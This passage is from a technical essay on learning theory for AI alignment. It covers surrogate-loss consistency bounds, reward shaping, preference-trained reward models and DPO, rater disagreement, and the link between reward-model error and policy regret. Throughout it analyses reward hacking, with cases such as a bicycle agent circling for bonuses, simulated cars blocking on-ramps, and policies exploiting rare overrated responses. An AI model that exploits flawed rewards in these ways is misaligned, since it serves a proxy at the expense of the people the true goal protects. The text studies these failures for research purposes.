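for every $h$ in the class, where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function that plays the part of the inverse of $\psi$. The new terms $M(\mathcal{H})$ and $M_\phi(\mathcal{H})$ are *minimizability gaps*, one for each loss. To compute a gap, find the lowest risk that a single member of the class can achieve on all emails. Then find the lowest risk possible if a different member of the class could handle each email, and subtract. The gap measures how much the class loses because one setting of its parameters has to serve every input.

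In the example, each kind of email can separately reach a hinge loss of zero, the spam with a weight of 1 and the newsletters with a weight of −0.1, so the gap for the hinge loss is the full 0.99. The gap for the 0–1 loss is 0.10, because the best single weight misclassifies 10% of the emails. For the hinge loss in this class, $\Gamma(t) = t$, and the filter that training selects has zero surrogate regret within the class. The bound then implies that this filter is at most $0.99 - 0.10 = 0.89$ worse than the best filter in the class, and the actual difference is 0.80.

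The repaired theorem correctly describes this failure but does not prevent it. *A Universal Growth Rate* states that in a restricted class, driving the surrogate regret to zero cannot in general guarantee that the target regret goes to zero, and that under general conditions any bound relating the two must include the gaps. A better class removes the problem. With an added constant term, the link-counting filter could separate the two kinds of email perfectly, and both gaps would be zero.

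The gap vanishes in two standard cases, when the class contains all measurable functions and when some member of it achieves zero loss. *A Universal Growth Rate* describes the second case as particularly relevant to complex neural networks. That seems reasonable for tasks with clear-cut labels, but no network can achieve zero loss when recipients disagree about the same text, as they do about the newsletter. One then has to argue that the gap is small because the network is flexible enough to score each email almost independently, which is harder to check. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the distribution that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise. Claiming that an H-consistency bound protects a particular network therefore means assuming something about the size of a gap that nobody has measured.

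The bounds still improve on applying the 2006 theorem to a restricted class. The older approach gives a bound that includes the whole *approximation error*, the difference between the best risk in the class and the best risk of any function. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) proves that the gap of a surrogate loss never exceeds its approximation error and can be strictly smaller.

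Limiting the size of the scores can also weaken the guarantee. Zhong considers linear filters whose constant term lies between $-B$ and $B$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(z)$ becomes $\min(B, 1)\,z$. An email with none of the features the filter uses gets a score equal to the constant term. If $B = 0.5$, that score can't exceed 0.5 in size, so the difference in loss between a right and a wrong answer is only half as large as with $B = 1$. With both gaps at zero, a surrogate regret of 0.02 then guarantees a target regret of at most 0.04 instead of 0.02. Mohri and Zhong show that when the task is to rank pairs of responses, score differences can be so small that the usual losses have no useful guarantee.

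Even in binary classification, the usual surrogates lack a useful guarantee for some written targets. Suppose the mail provider wants the filter to classify an email and every slightly altered version of it correctly, since spammers reword their messages. This target, the *adversarial* 0–1 loss, has an exact formula. The obvious surrogate is a convex loss evaluated at the worst alteration, but Zhong proves that it has no non-trivial H-consistency bound under mild assumptions that most hypothesis classes used in practice meet. A non-convex alternative that caps the penalty for any one email at 1 does have such a bound.

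### Potential-based rewards

Designers who write rewards by hand face a similar problem when the task has an exact score. They add bonuses to help an agent learn, but they want the agent that does best on the modified reward to also do best on the original one. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies a form of bonus that guarantees this.

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state $s$ takes an action, moves to a state $s'$ with a probability that depends on both, and collects a reward. Its return is the sum of all its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps in the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state, typically higher for states nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

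$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along any path. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first. Each later step cancels part of the one before it, and the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

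provided that the potentials are bounded and that any state that ends the task has a potential of zero. The total depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore shift the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy before the change is still the best one after it.

A small example shows how a different bonus can go wrong. A robot starts in a hallway, one step from a doorway. From the doorway, it can step to its charger or back to the hallway. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without any bonus, going straight to the charger has a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step, and pacing between the hallway and doorway forever has a return of 0.

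Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.9 for every step from the hallway to the doorway, as encouragement. Going straight to the charger is then worth $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$. Pacing for ever collects the bonus on every second step and is worth

$$0.9 \times (1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \approx 4.74$$

so the best policy is never to reach the charger. A potential of 1 for the doorway and 0 everywhere else gives the same bonus of 0.9 for entering the doorway but also deducts 1 for leaving it, in either direction. After discounting, the deduction cancels the bonus exactly. The direct route is worth 0.9 again and pacing is worth 0.

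Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. In one case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus indefinitely. The participant in the Hungry Thirsty study whose reward kept the agent at the water made much the same mistake. With a potential for not being thirsty, the agent would have received a bonus once for drinking and lost it when thirst returned, so it would have gained nothing extra by waiting at the water.

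As with calibration, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Ng and colleagues prove that a bonus of any other form may make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer makes further assumptions about how that environment works. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to characterise every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

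This guarantee is in some ways stronger than the one for classifiers. All returns from a given starting state shift by the same amount, so a policy's regret on the shaped reward equals its regret on the original, with no square root. The order of the policies is also the same within any restricted class of them, so there is no minimizability gap. The cancellation happens along every path separately, so the guarantee still holds when a policy visits different states as it learns.

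The guarantee covers how policies compare with one another, but not how quickly an agent finds a good one. A potential-based bonus can still slow learning if its potentials are badly chosen. The guarantee also requires an original reward to add the bonus to. The designer of the charging robot had one, a reward of 1 for reaching the charger.

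## Working out what a preference-trained reward model is consistent with

The natural target loss for a reward model is the *pairwise ranking error*, the share of recorded choices that the model ranks in the opposite order. Training applies the logistic loss to the difference between two scores instead of to a filter's score. If training could set that difference separately for every pair, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues would still apply, so driving the logistic regret to zero would drive the ranking regret to zero.

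But a reward model scores single responses. Three responses A, B and C have three score differences, and any two of them fix the third:

$$r(A) - r(C) = \big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + \big(r(B) - r(C)\big)$$

So even a network that can give any response any score can't freely set the differences between scores. Whether this does any harm depends on how people choose between responses.

### If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model

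The Bradley–Terry model assigns a latent reward $r^*(x,y)$ to response $y$ on prompt $x$. Under this model, when one of two responses has a latent reward higher by $t$, people pick it with probability $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. This probability is 73% for a difference of 1 and 95% for a difference of 3.

If a share $\eta$ of raters pick the first response in a pair, the average logistic loss on that pair is lowest when the score difference equals the log-odds, $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$. Under the model, these log-odds equal the difference in latent reward, so they add up as the first equation requires, and one set of scores minimizes the loss on every pair at once. Mohri and Zhong prove that the logistic loss then has no minimizability gap, provided that the class of reward models contains $r^*$. With unlimited data that links all the responses, the fit recovers $r^*$ up to a constant for each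 prompt.

Preference data can determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes none of those comparisons, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself, scoring each response by $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. It needs no separate reward model because, for the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, this score equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

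The model makes strong predictions. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the log-odds are 0.20 and 2.94. Their sum is 3.14, so the model requires A to beat C about 96% of the time.

### Three responses that break the assumption

Suppose A beats C only 55% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common in the data. Careful, consistent raters could produce these results. Half of them might rank the responses A > B > C, 5% A > C > B, and 45% B > C > A. Response A is then polarising, because 55% of raters think it is the best of the three and 45% think it is the worst.

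The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. It is wrong in 45% of comparisons between A and B, 45% between A and C, and 5% between B and C. Its average error is 0.317, and no order does better. But the logistic fit scores B at 0.44, A at 0 and C at −0.89, which gives the order B, A, C, with an average error of 0.35. More data doesn't correct the order, because the recorded shares converge to these percentages and the fitted scores converge to these values.

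| Pair | Recorded share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

The problem comes from the lopsided pair, B and C. Matching its share would require B to lead C by 2.94, while matching the other two pairs would require B and C to be level. The fitted lead falls between these two values, which misses each share by 16 percentage points and puts B above A.

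Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the general rule. At the minimum of the logistic loss, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. For equally common pairs this means that, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

The right-hand side is the total of $y$'s win rates. If we add $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to the left-hand side for $y$ against itself, it becomes the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A response with a higher total must therefore have a higher score. The totals here are 1.40 for B, 1.10 for A and 0.50 for C.

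The class of all scoring functions has a minimizability gap of 0.10 for the logistic loss and zero for the ranking error. Training reaches zero logistic regret within that class but still has a ranking regret of 0.033. Although this error is small, the scores rank the wrong response, B, first, so a policy trained on them would learn to produce B.

### Other losses on pairs

Swapping the logistic loss for another convex loss does not remove the problem. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) studied how to rank items such as web pages from partial preferences. They proved that finding the scores with the lowest expected pairwise error is NP-hard. Three responses have only six possible orders, but the number of orders grows factorially as responses are added, and majority preferences can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A computer can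 minimise a convex loss efficiently, so no convex loss on these data can be consistent with the pairwise error unless P = NP.

Hardness alone does not rule out a consistent loss in easy cases, so Duchi and colleagues also examined a low-noise condition under which the best order is obvious. The net preference for $i$ over $j$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$ minus the number of times $j$ beat $i$. The condition requires that whenever people favour $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, the net preference for $i$ over $k$ is at least the net preference for $i$ over $j$ plus that for $j$ over $k$. The A, B, C example fails this condition because 0.10 is less than 0.10 plus 0.90. Duchi and colleagues prove that no convex loss applied to score differences is consistent, even when the condition holds.

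Unequal numbers of comparisons can cause this second failure with the logistic loss. Suppose A beats C in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, B beats C in 90 of 100, and A beats B in 55 of 100. The net preferences are 100, 80 and 10, so the condition holds and the best order is A, B, C. The fitted scores are 0 for C, 0.28 for A and 0.87 for B. The 1,000 comparisons between A and C keep their scores close, while B's 90% win rate against C raises its score above both.

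Duchi and colleagues propose combining many people's judgments before fitting a model. The simplest version is a majority vote on each pair. In the first example, A then beats both rivals, B beats C, and the fit puts A first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce their labels to majority votes, which amounts to the *Copeland rule* of ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win. Majority voting requires several judgments of the same pair and discards the difference between a 55% majority and a 95% one.

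One can also ask raters a different question. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, consider documents with several possible labels, each of which is either relevant or irrelevant. The target counts the irrelevant labels ranked above relevant ones. For labels $i$ and $j$,

$$P(i \text{ only}) - P(j \text{ only}) = P(i) - P(j)$$

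where "only" means that the other label is irrelevant, because the cases in which both are relevant cancel. The best ranking therefore follows each label's own probability of being relevant, and circles can't arise. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that fitting a logistic loss to each label separately is consistent, with ranking regret at most a constant times the square root of the logistic regret. The usual losses on pairs of labels are inconsistent for the same target. Raters who marked each chat response as acceptable or unacceptable, instead of comparing two, would supply data of this kind.

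### When a network can hardly separate two responses

The results so far assume that the network can give any response any score. Mohri and Zhong prove a negative result for classes of models that can't. They call a class *equicontinuous*, in a weaker sense than usual, if for every $\epsilon > 0$ some prompt has two different responses that no model in the class scores more than $\epsilon$ apart. Their example is near-synonyms. If an equicontinuous class also includes the model that scores everything zero and, for every pair, a model that gets the order right, then any H-consistency bound that holds for all distributions must allow a ranking regret of 1, the largest possible value, even when the logistic regret is zero.

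The proof needs only one pair of responses, which the class can separate by at most 0.01, with every rater preferring the second. Some model in the class orders them correctly, so the lowest possible ranking error is 0. The model that scores everything zero produces a tie, which the definition counts as a win for the first response, so its ranking error is 1. Its logistic loss is also 1. No model in the class has a logistic loss below $\log_2(1+e^{-0.01}) \approx 0.993$, so the zero model's logistic regret is at most about 0.007. As the maximum separation $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the logistic regret also approaches 0, while the ranking regret stays at 1.

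The proof first fixes the class of models, then finds a pair of responses that the class can hardly separate, and then puts all the data on that pair. It therefore refutes a guarantee for every distribution, but leaves open what happens on a data set whose responses the network separates easily. The failure also cannot occur if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the latent reward, because the latent rewards of such a pair would then differ by at most 0.01. Raters would split almost evenly, and misordering the pair would add at most half a percentage point of regret.

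The quantity that vanishes is regret within the class, not the loss itself. Under the logistic loss, a misordered or tied pair has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is never smaller than the share of misordered pairs, and an average loss of 0.05 leaves at most 5% of them wrong. The stronger claim in the abstract of *Mind the Gap*, that "minimizing the surrogate loss to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, is therefore false for this loss. In the one-pair proof, the loss stays near 1, which is what guessing achieves, and an engineer would notice. The bound is less useful with real raters because they disagree. If they split 70–30 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.88, which guarantees only that the error is at most 88%.

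Finally, the theorem excludes models whose scores can grow without limit. If multiplying a model's scores by any positive number gives another model in the class, then the score gap for any pair that some model orders correctly can be made arbitrarily large. Mohri and Zhong describe large language models as naturally equicontinuous, but later attribute the success of margin methods to the same models having unbounded scores. A class that can order every pair correctly cannot be equicontinuous and also have unbounded scores. The theorem suits networks with a cap on their weights or outputs, or fine-tuning that can change the scores only by a limited amount.

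### Asking for a margin

The remedy in *Mind the Gap* is to demand a lead. Training replaces the loss $\phi(m)$ with $\phi(m - \delta)$, where $m$ is the preferred response's lead and $\delta$ is the lead that training asks for. A misordered pair now costs at least $\phi(-\delta)$, which gives the bound

$$R(h) - R^*(\mathcal{H}) + M(\mathcal{H}) \le \frac{R_{\phi_\delta}(h) - R_{\phi_\delta}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{\phi_\delta}(\mathcal{H})}{\phi(-\delta)} + A_\delta(\mathcal{H})$$

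where $\phi_\delta$ is the shifted loss. The new term $A_\delta(\mathcal{H})$ is an approximation gap. To compute it, take the lowest average shifted loss that the class could achieve if it handled every pair separately, divide by $\phi(-\delta)$, and subtract the lowest ranking error achievable in the same way.

Mohri and Zhong find this gap negligible for models with unbounded scores. Their proof also assumes that some model orders every recorded choice correctly, which rules out any disagreement between raters. If raters split 70–30 on a single pair and $\delta = 1$, the logistic loss has a gap of 0.54, no matter how large the scores can get.

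When scores can't grow, the original difficulty reappears in the gap. In the one-pair example, the right-hand side of the bound is exactly 1 for the model that scores everything zero, so the bound still permits total failure. The paper calls a margin necessary for consistency, but in the case that motivated the margin, the bound is vacuous with or without one. A margin of 1 doesn't fix the three-response example either, because the fit still puts B first. Duchi and colleagues had already proved that convex losses whose margins depend on the strength of each recorded preference are inconsistent, even under their low-noise condition.

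Margins may still help in practice. Mohri and Zhong test SA-DPO, a version of DPO whose margin is proportional to the distance in meaning between the two responses, so responses that mean nearly the same thing need only a small margin. They compare it with plain DPO and with SimPO, which uses a fixed margin. The table gives the share of test pairs that each method ordered correctly, averaged over five runs. The model was Llama-3-8B for UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B for DPO-Mix-7k. "Similar" pairs are those whose distance in meaning is below the median.

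| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains over DPO are about two percentage points, except on the most ambiguous pairs, where they reach eleven. Plain DPO also does far better than the theorem's worst case. A learned judge preferred the Qwen model's responses after SA-DPO training to those after plain DPO on 58.5% of 200 prompts. Sampling error alone gives that figure a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 65%.

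Two smaller experiments are harder to interpret. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to the relaxed margin on synonyms. But SA-DPO also separated the responses in these pairs more strongly, with final score differences of about 6.3 compared with 1.7 for DPO, which is odd because the method is meant to keep models from learning differences that don't exist.

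The other experiment required a margin of 1 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. The logistic loss reached 71.6% accuracy, a squared loss 94.5% and a cubic hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)^3$, 99.7%. The researchers expected this order, because losses that rise more steeply for wrong answers have a smaller approximation gap when scores are limited. But human choices are too noisy for any model to predict 99.7% of new ones, so these figures probably measure how well each loss fitted its training pairs.

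### Raters who want different things

Among the polarised raters from earlier, 45% think A is the worst response, so it is not clear that A should come first, and the fit's ranking error of 0.35 instead of 0.317 may not be a defect. Ordering responses by total wins is an old voting rule called the *Borda count*. It favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Halpern and colleagues also repeat the standard complaint that the rule rewards blandness.

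Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or what day it was. In HH-RLHF, raters judged helpfulness in one set of comparisons and harmlessness in another. If an engineer pools the two sets, the instruction becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and there is enough data, the logistic fit orders responses by Borda count whatever the hidden context is.

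Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of usefulness when a response covers the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The response without it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, although covering the grant would raise average usefulness by 3.2 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on numerical ratings would recover the average instead. However, Duchi and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research on how inconsistently people assign numbers to several items.

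A rater who knows how the reward model is fitted may also get a better result by misreporting, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite. To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide spread shows where the data conflict, and a policy can then avoid responses with a large chance of a low score. They report that this substantially reduced the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety training.

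Borda count also depends on which rival responses happen to be in the data. If an engineer never samples response C, the only comparison left is A against B, which A wins. If the responses for comparison come from a pool in which A and B are equally common, B ranks first only when C makes up more than a ninth of the pool. The ranking can therefore change even though nobody's preferences do. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions of each answer can affect the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a loss that gives less weight to crowded groups of responses and provably limits this effect, though it requires choosing a measure of similarity.

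Restricting the class of reward functions can make the fitted reward depart even from the Borda order. If the fit gives every response its own score, a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem, due to Ge and co-workers, that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For the logistic loss and a broad family of other convex losses, there are populations in which every rater prefers one response to another but the fitted reward ranks them the other way. Because the same weights apply to every comparison, the fit can misorder a unanimous pair whose features differ little in order to reduce the loss on pairs whose features differ a lot.

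### What comparisons leave out

The Pell Grant example depends on how much people care, and a single choice reveals little about that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility can be lost as a result. Each user in its model has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$ and chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule based on their own utilities, picking $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$. The number $s$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. An alignment method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population.

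A case with $s = 5$ shows why some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 32% of users value $y$ at 1 and $y'$ at 0, and the other 68% value $y$ at 0 and $y'$ at 0.2. The first group almost always picks $y$, and the second picks $y'$ 73% of the time, so overall each response wins half of the comparisons. Average utility is 0.32 for $y$ and 0.14 for $y'$. If the two responses swapped names, the comparison data would look the same, so no method can tell from the data which response has the higher average utility.

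Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. When nothing holds the policy close to its reference, fitting one reward and maximising it has a distortion of at least roughly $s$ for large $s$, and at most a constant times $s^2$. With a limit on KL divergence, it can grow exponentially in $s$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy to win pairwise comparisons against any other policy, without fitting a reward, and its distortion stays near the minimum of $s/2$ in both settings. These figures describe worst cases, and a population with similar tastes may lose very little.

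Better data can recover some of what single comparisons miss. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify how many raters of each type there are, provided the data records which answers came from the same rater. An engineer can then optimise any chosen summary of the raters' welfare.

### The target that training reaches

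Under all these conditions, minimising the logistic loss on comparisons makes the recorded choices as probable as the model class allows when every response has a single score. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the class contains the latent reward, this also recovers the reward and minimises the pairwise error. Otherwise, a flexible enough model orders responses by how often they beat the responses sampled for comparison, which may differ both from the order with the fewest errors and from the order by average benefit.

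If many raters judge the same pairs, an engineer can partly check which case applies by comparing the reward model's predicted shares with the recorded ones. In the three-response example, a prediction of 39% against a recorded 55% would reveal the misfit. A good match is evidence that the model's predictions reflect these raters' preferences about similar responses. It doesn't show what the raters would have chosen with more time or better knowledge, or how strongly they cared.

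## Carrying a guarantee from the reward model to the policy

A policy trained on a reward model's scores can be as bad as the worst possible policy, even if a true reward exists and the scores are close to it on the responses in the reward model's data.

For example, a user asks a chat model whether two medicines are safe to take together, and only three responses are possible:

| Response | True reward | Share of the data | Reward model's score |
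|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Vague | 0.5 | 9.95% | 0.5 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0.05% | 1 |

The reward model misjudges only the dangerous response, but by the full range of the true reward. That response has a probability of 0.0005 in the data, so the average error is 0.0005. An engineer who checks a thousand random responses has a 61% chance of missing the mistake.

The dangerous response ties with the correct one for the top score, so a policy that always gives the dangerous response is optimal under the reward model. That policy has a *normalised regret* of 1, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. If the reward model scored the dangerous response even slightly above 1, that policy would be the only optimal one. The later examples assume this higher score.

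### Error-regret mismatch

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error and high regret an *error-regret mismatch* and study which data distributions prevent it. They define safety relative to a true reward, a tolerance $\epsilon$ for the reward model's average error (as a fraction of the true reward's range), and a limit $L$ on normalised regret. A data distribution is *safe* if, for every reward model within the tolerance, every policy that is optimal under that model has regret below $L$.

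If the data gives some probability to every action in every state, a small enough tolerance makes it safe. In a summary of the paper for the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives a condition that is sufficient:

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\operatorname{range} J}{\operatorname{range} R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

Here $D(s,a)$ is the probability of state $s$ and action $a$ in the data, $\operatorname{range} R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and $\operatorname{range} J$ is the difference between the highest and lowest returns. A one-step task has no later rewards to discount, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the two ranges are equal. For regret below 0.1, the condition in the medicine example is therefore $\epsilon < 0.0005 \times 0.1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.000035. The reward model's error in that example is fourteen times this bound.

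The one-step case also shows why the least likely action matters. A policy will choose a response that is worse than the best one by $L$ only if the reward model's errors on those two responses add up to at least $L$. Each error counts towards the average in proportion to the response's probability, which is at least $\min D$, so the average error must be at least $L \cdot \min D$, or 0.00005 in the example. The general condition is stricter by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the paper shows that it can't be loosened by more than that.

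A chat model has far more than a million possible responses. Even with only a million, at least one has a probability of a millionth or less, so the condition requires an average error below 0.00000007.

The negative results start from a fixed tolerance $\epsilon$. A data distribution is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the data gives a total probability below $\epsilon$ to the actions that policy takes. This is because, as in the example, a reward model can overrate all of those actions and still keep its average error within the tolerance.

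In some cases, no data distribution is safe. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and a prompt has a thousand harmful responses. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, however the engineer collects the data. Fluri argues that chat models may well meet this condition, because a model can give the same harmful answer in many languages and styles, such as with an emoji in place of every space.

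For policies trained without a penalty, the paper also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the data distribution to be safe, expressed as a list of linear inequalities. In the medicine example with $L = 0.1$, the data is safe if $\epsilon$ is less than the probability of the dangerous response and less than half the probability of each of the other two responses, the vague one and the correct one. But writing these inequalities requires knowing which response is dangerous, and an engineer who knew that for every response would not need a reward model.

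### What a KL penalty changes

Under the usual KL penalty, with a price of drift $\beta$, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the dangerous response is only level with the correct one, the policy gives it with a probability of about 0.06%, barely more than the reference policy does. The penalty has almost removed the failure.

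A larger error can make the dangerous response as likely as the correct one. The reward model would have to score the dangerous response $0.1 \times \log(0.9/0.0005) \approx 0.75$ above the correct one, at 1.75. The average error would still be only 0.0009. If the dangerous response had a probability of one in a million, the required lead would be 1.37, but the average error would be just 0.0000024. As a response's probability falls, the required lead grows logarithmically, while the response's weight in the average error shrinks in direct proportion to its probability. Capping all scores at 1 would prevent the failure here, because the correct response already has the top score.

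Fluri and colleagues prove in general that a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a policy with lower regret than the reference policy, provided the data covers every action and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error tolerance, the data is unsafe if a worst-case policy's actions are rare enough in it. They prove a similar negative result for reward models trained on comparisons and policies trained with a KL penalty. It applies whenever every prompt has a response that is bad enough and unlikely enough under the reference policy.

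### Why classification is different

The spam filter's guarantee depended only on the loss because the filter's answers don't change which emails arrive. A policy, however, chooses the responses over which its true reward is averaged, and training makes it favour those with high scores, including any scored high by mistake. The condition for a safe policy therefore depends on the least likely action in the data, and a small average error on the responses in the data is weak evidence of a small error on those the policy chooses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces instead of by its prediction error on reference data.

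These negative results describe the worst case. One bad reward model within the tolerance is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri expects deep learning to do better. A network that has learned to penalise a harmful answer in English may also penalise it in French, but the theorems don't account for such generalisation. The paper offers the results as a possible explanation for jailbreaks, but the theorems don't establish that jailbreaks arise this way, and Fluri leaves open how many observed failures of chat models do. He calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use, which seems right.

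### Coverage

A more useful bound replaces the least likely action with a measure of how far a particular policy moves away from the data. For a policy $\pi$ on a single prompt, the *coverage coefficient* is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

It is 1 for the reference policy, which here supplies the data, and larger for policies that favour responses the data seldom contains. If $r^*$ is the true reward, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

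$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\hat r - r^*)^2}$$

so the average error on a policy's own responses is at most the square root of its coverage coefficient times the mean squared error on the data.

In the medicine example, the mean squared error is 0.0005. The policy that always gives the correct response has a coverage coefficient of $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$, so the reward model's error on that policy is at most 0.024. The policy that always gives the dangerous response has a coefficient of $1/0.0005 = 2{,}000$, so the bound is 1, which equals the actual error.

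The training method determines which of these coefficients matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares maximising the reward model outright with *pessimism*, which lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain. The bound for outright maximisation depends on the worst coverage among all the policies that training might select, while the bound for pessimism depends only on the coverage of the best policy. In the example, these coefficients are 2,000 and 1.11 respectively. However, pessimism is harder to implement and can require an upper limit on the reward model's error, which engineers don't have.

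### Correlated proxies

The bounds so far assume that the reward model's scores are numerically close to the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the two are correlated. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to follow the goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, high average speeds go with short commutes as long as people drive normally. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing but left everyone on the ramps stuck.

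A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For a chat model, the base policy is the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. They prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_0)}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

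for any policy $\pi$ that only does things the base policy $\pi_0$ sometimes does. $J$ and $\tilde J$ are a policy's average true and proxy rewards, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the coverage coefficient minus 1, computed over states and actions when the task has more than one step.

To derive the bound, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, and another policy can raise that average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any proxy gain beyond $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ must therefore come from the true reward.

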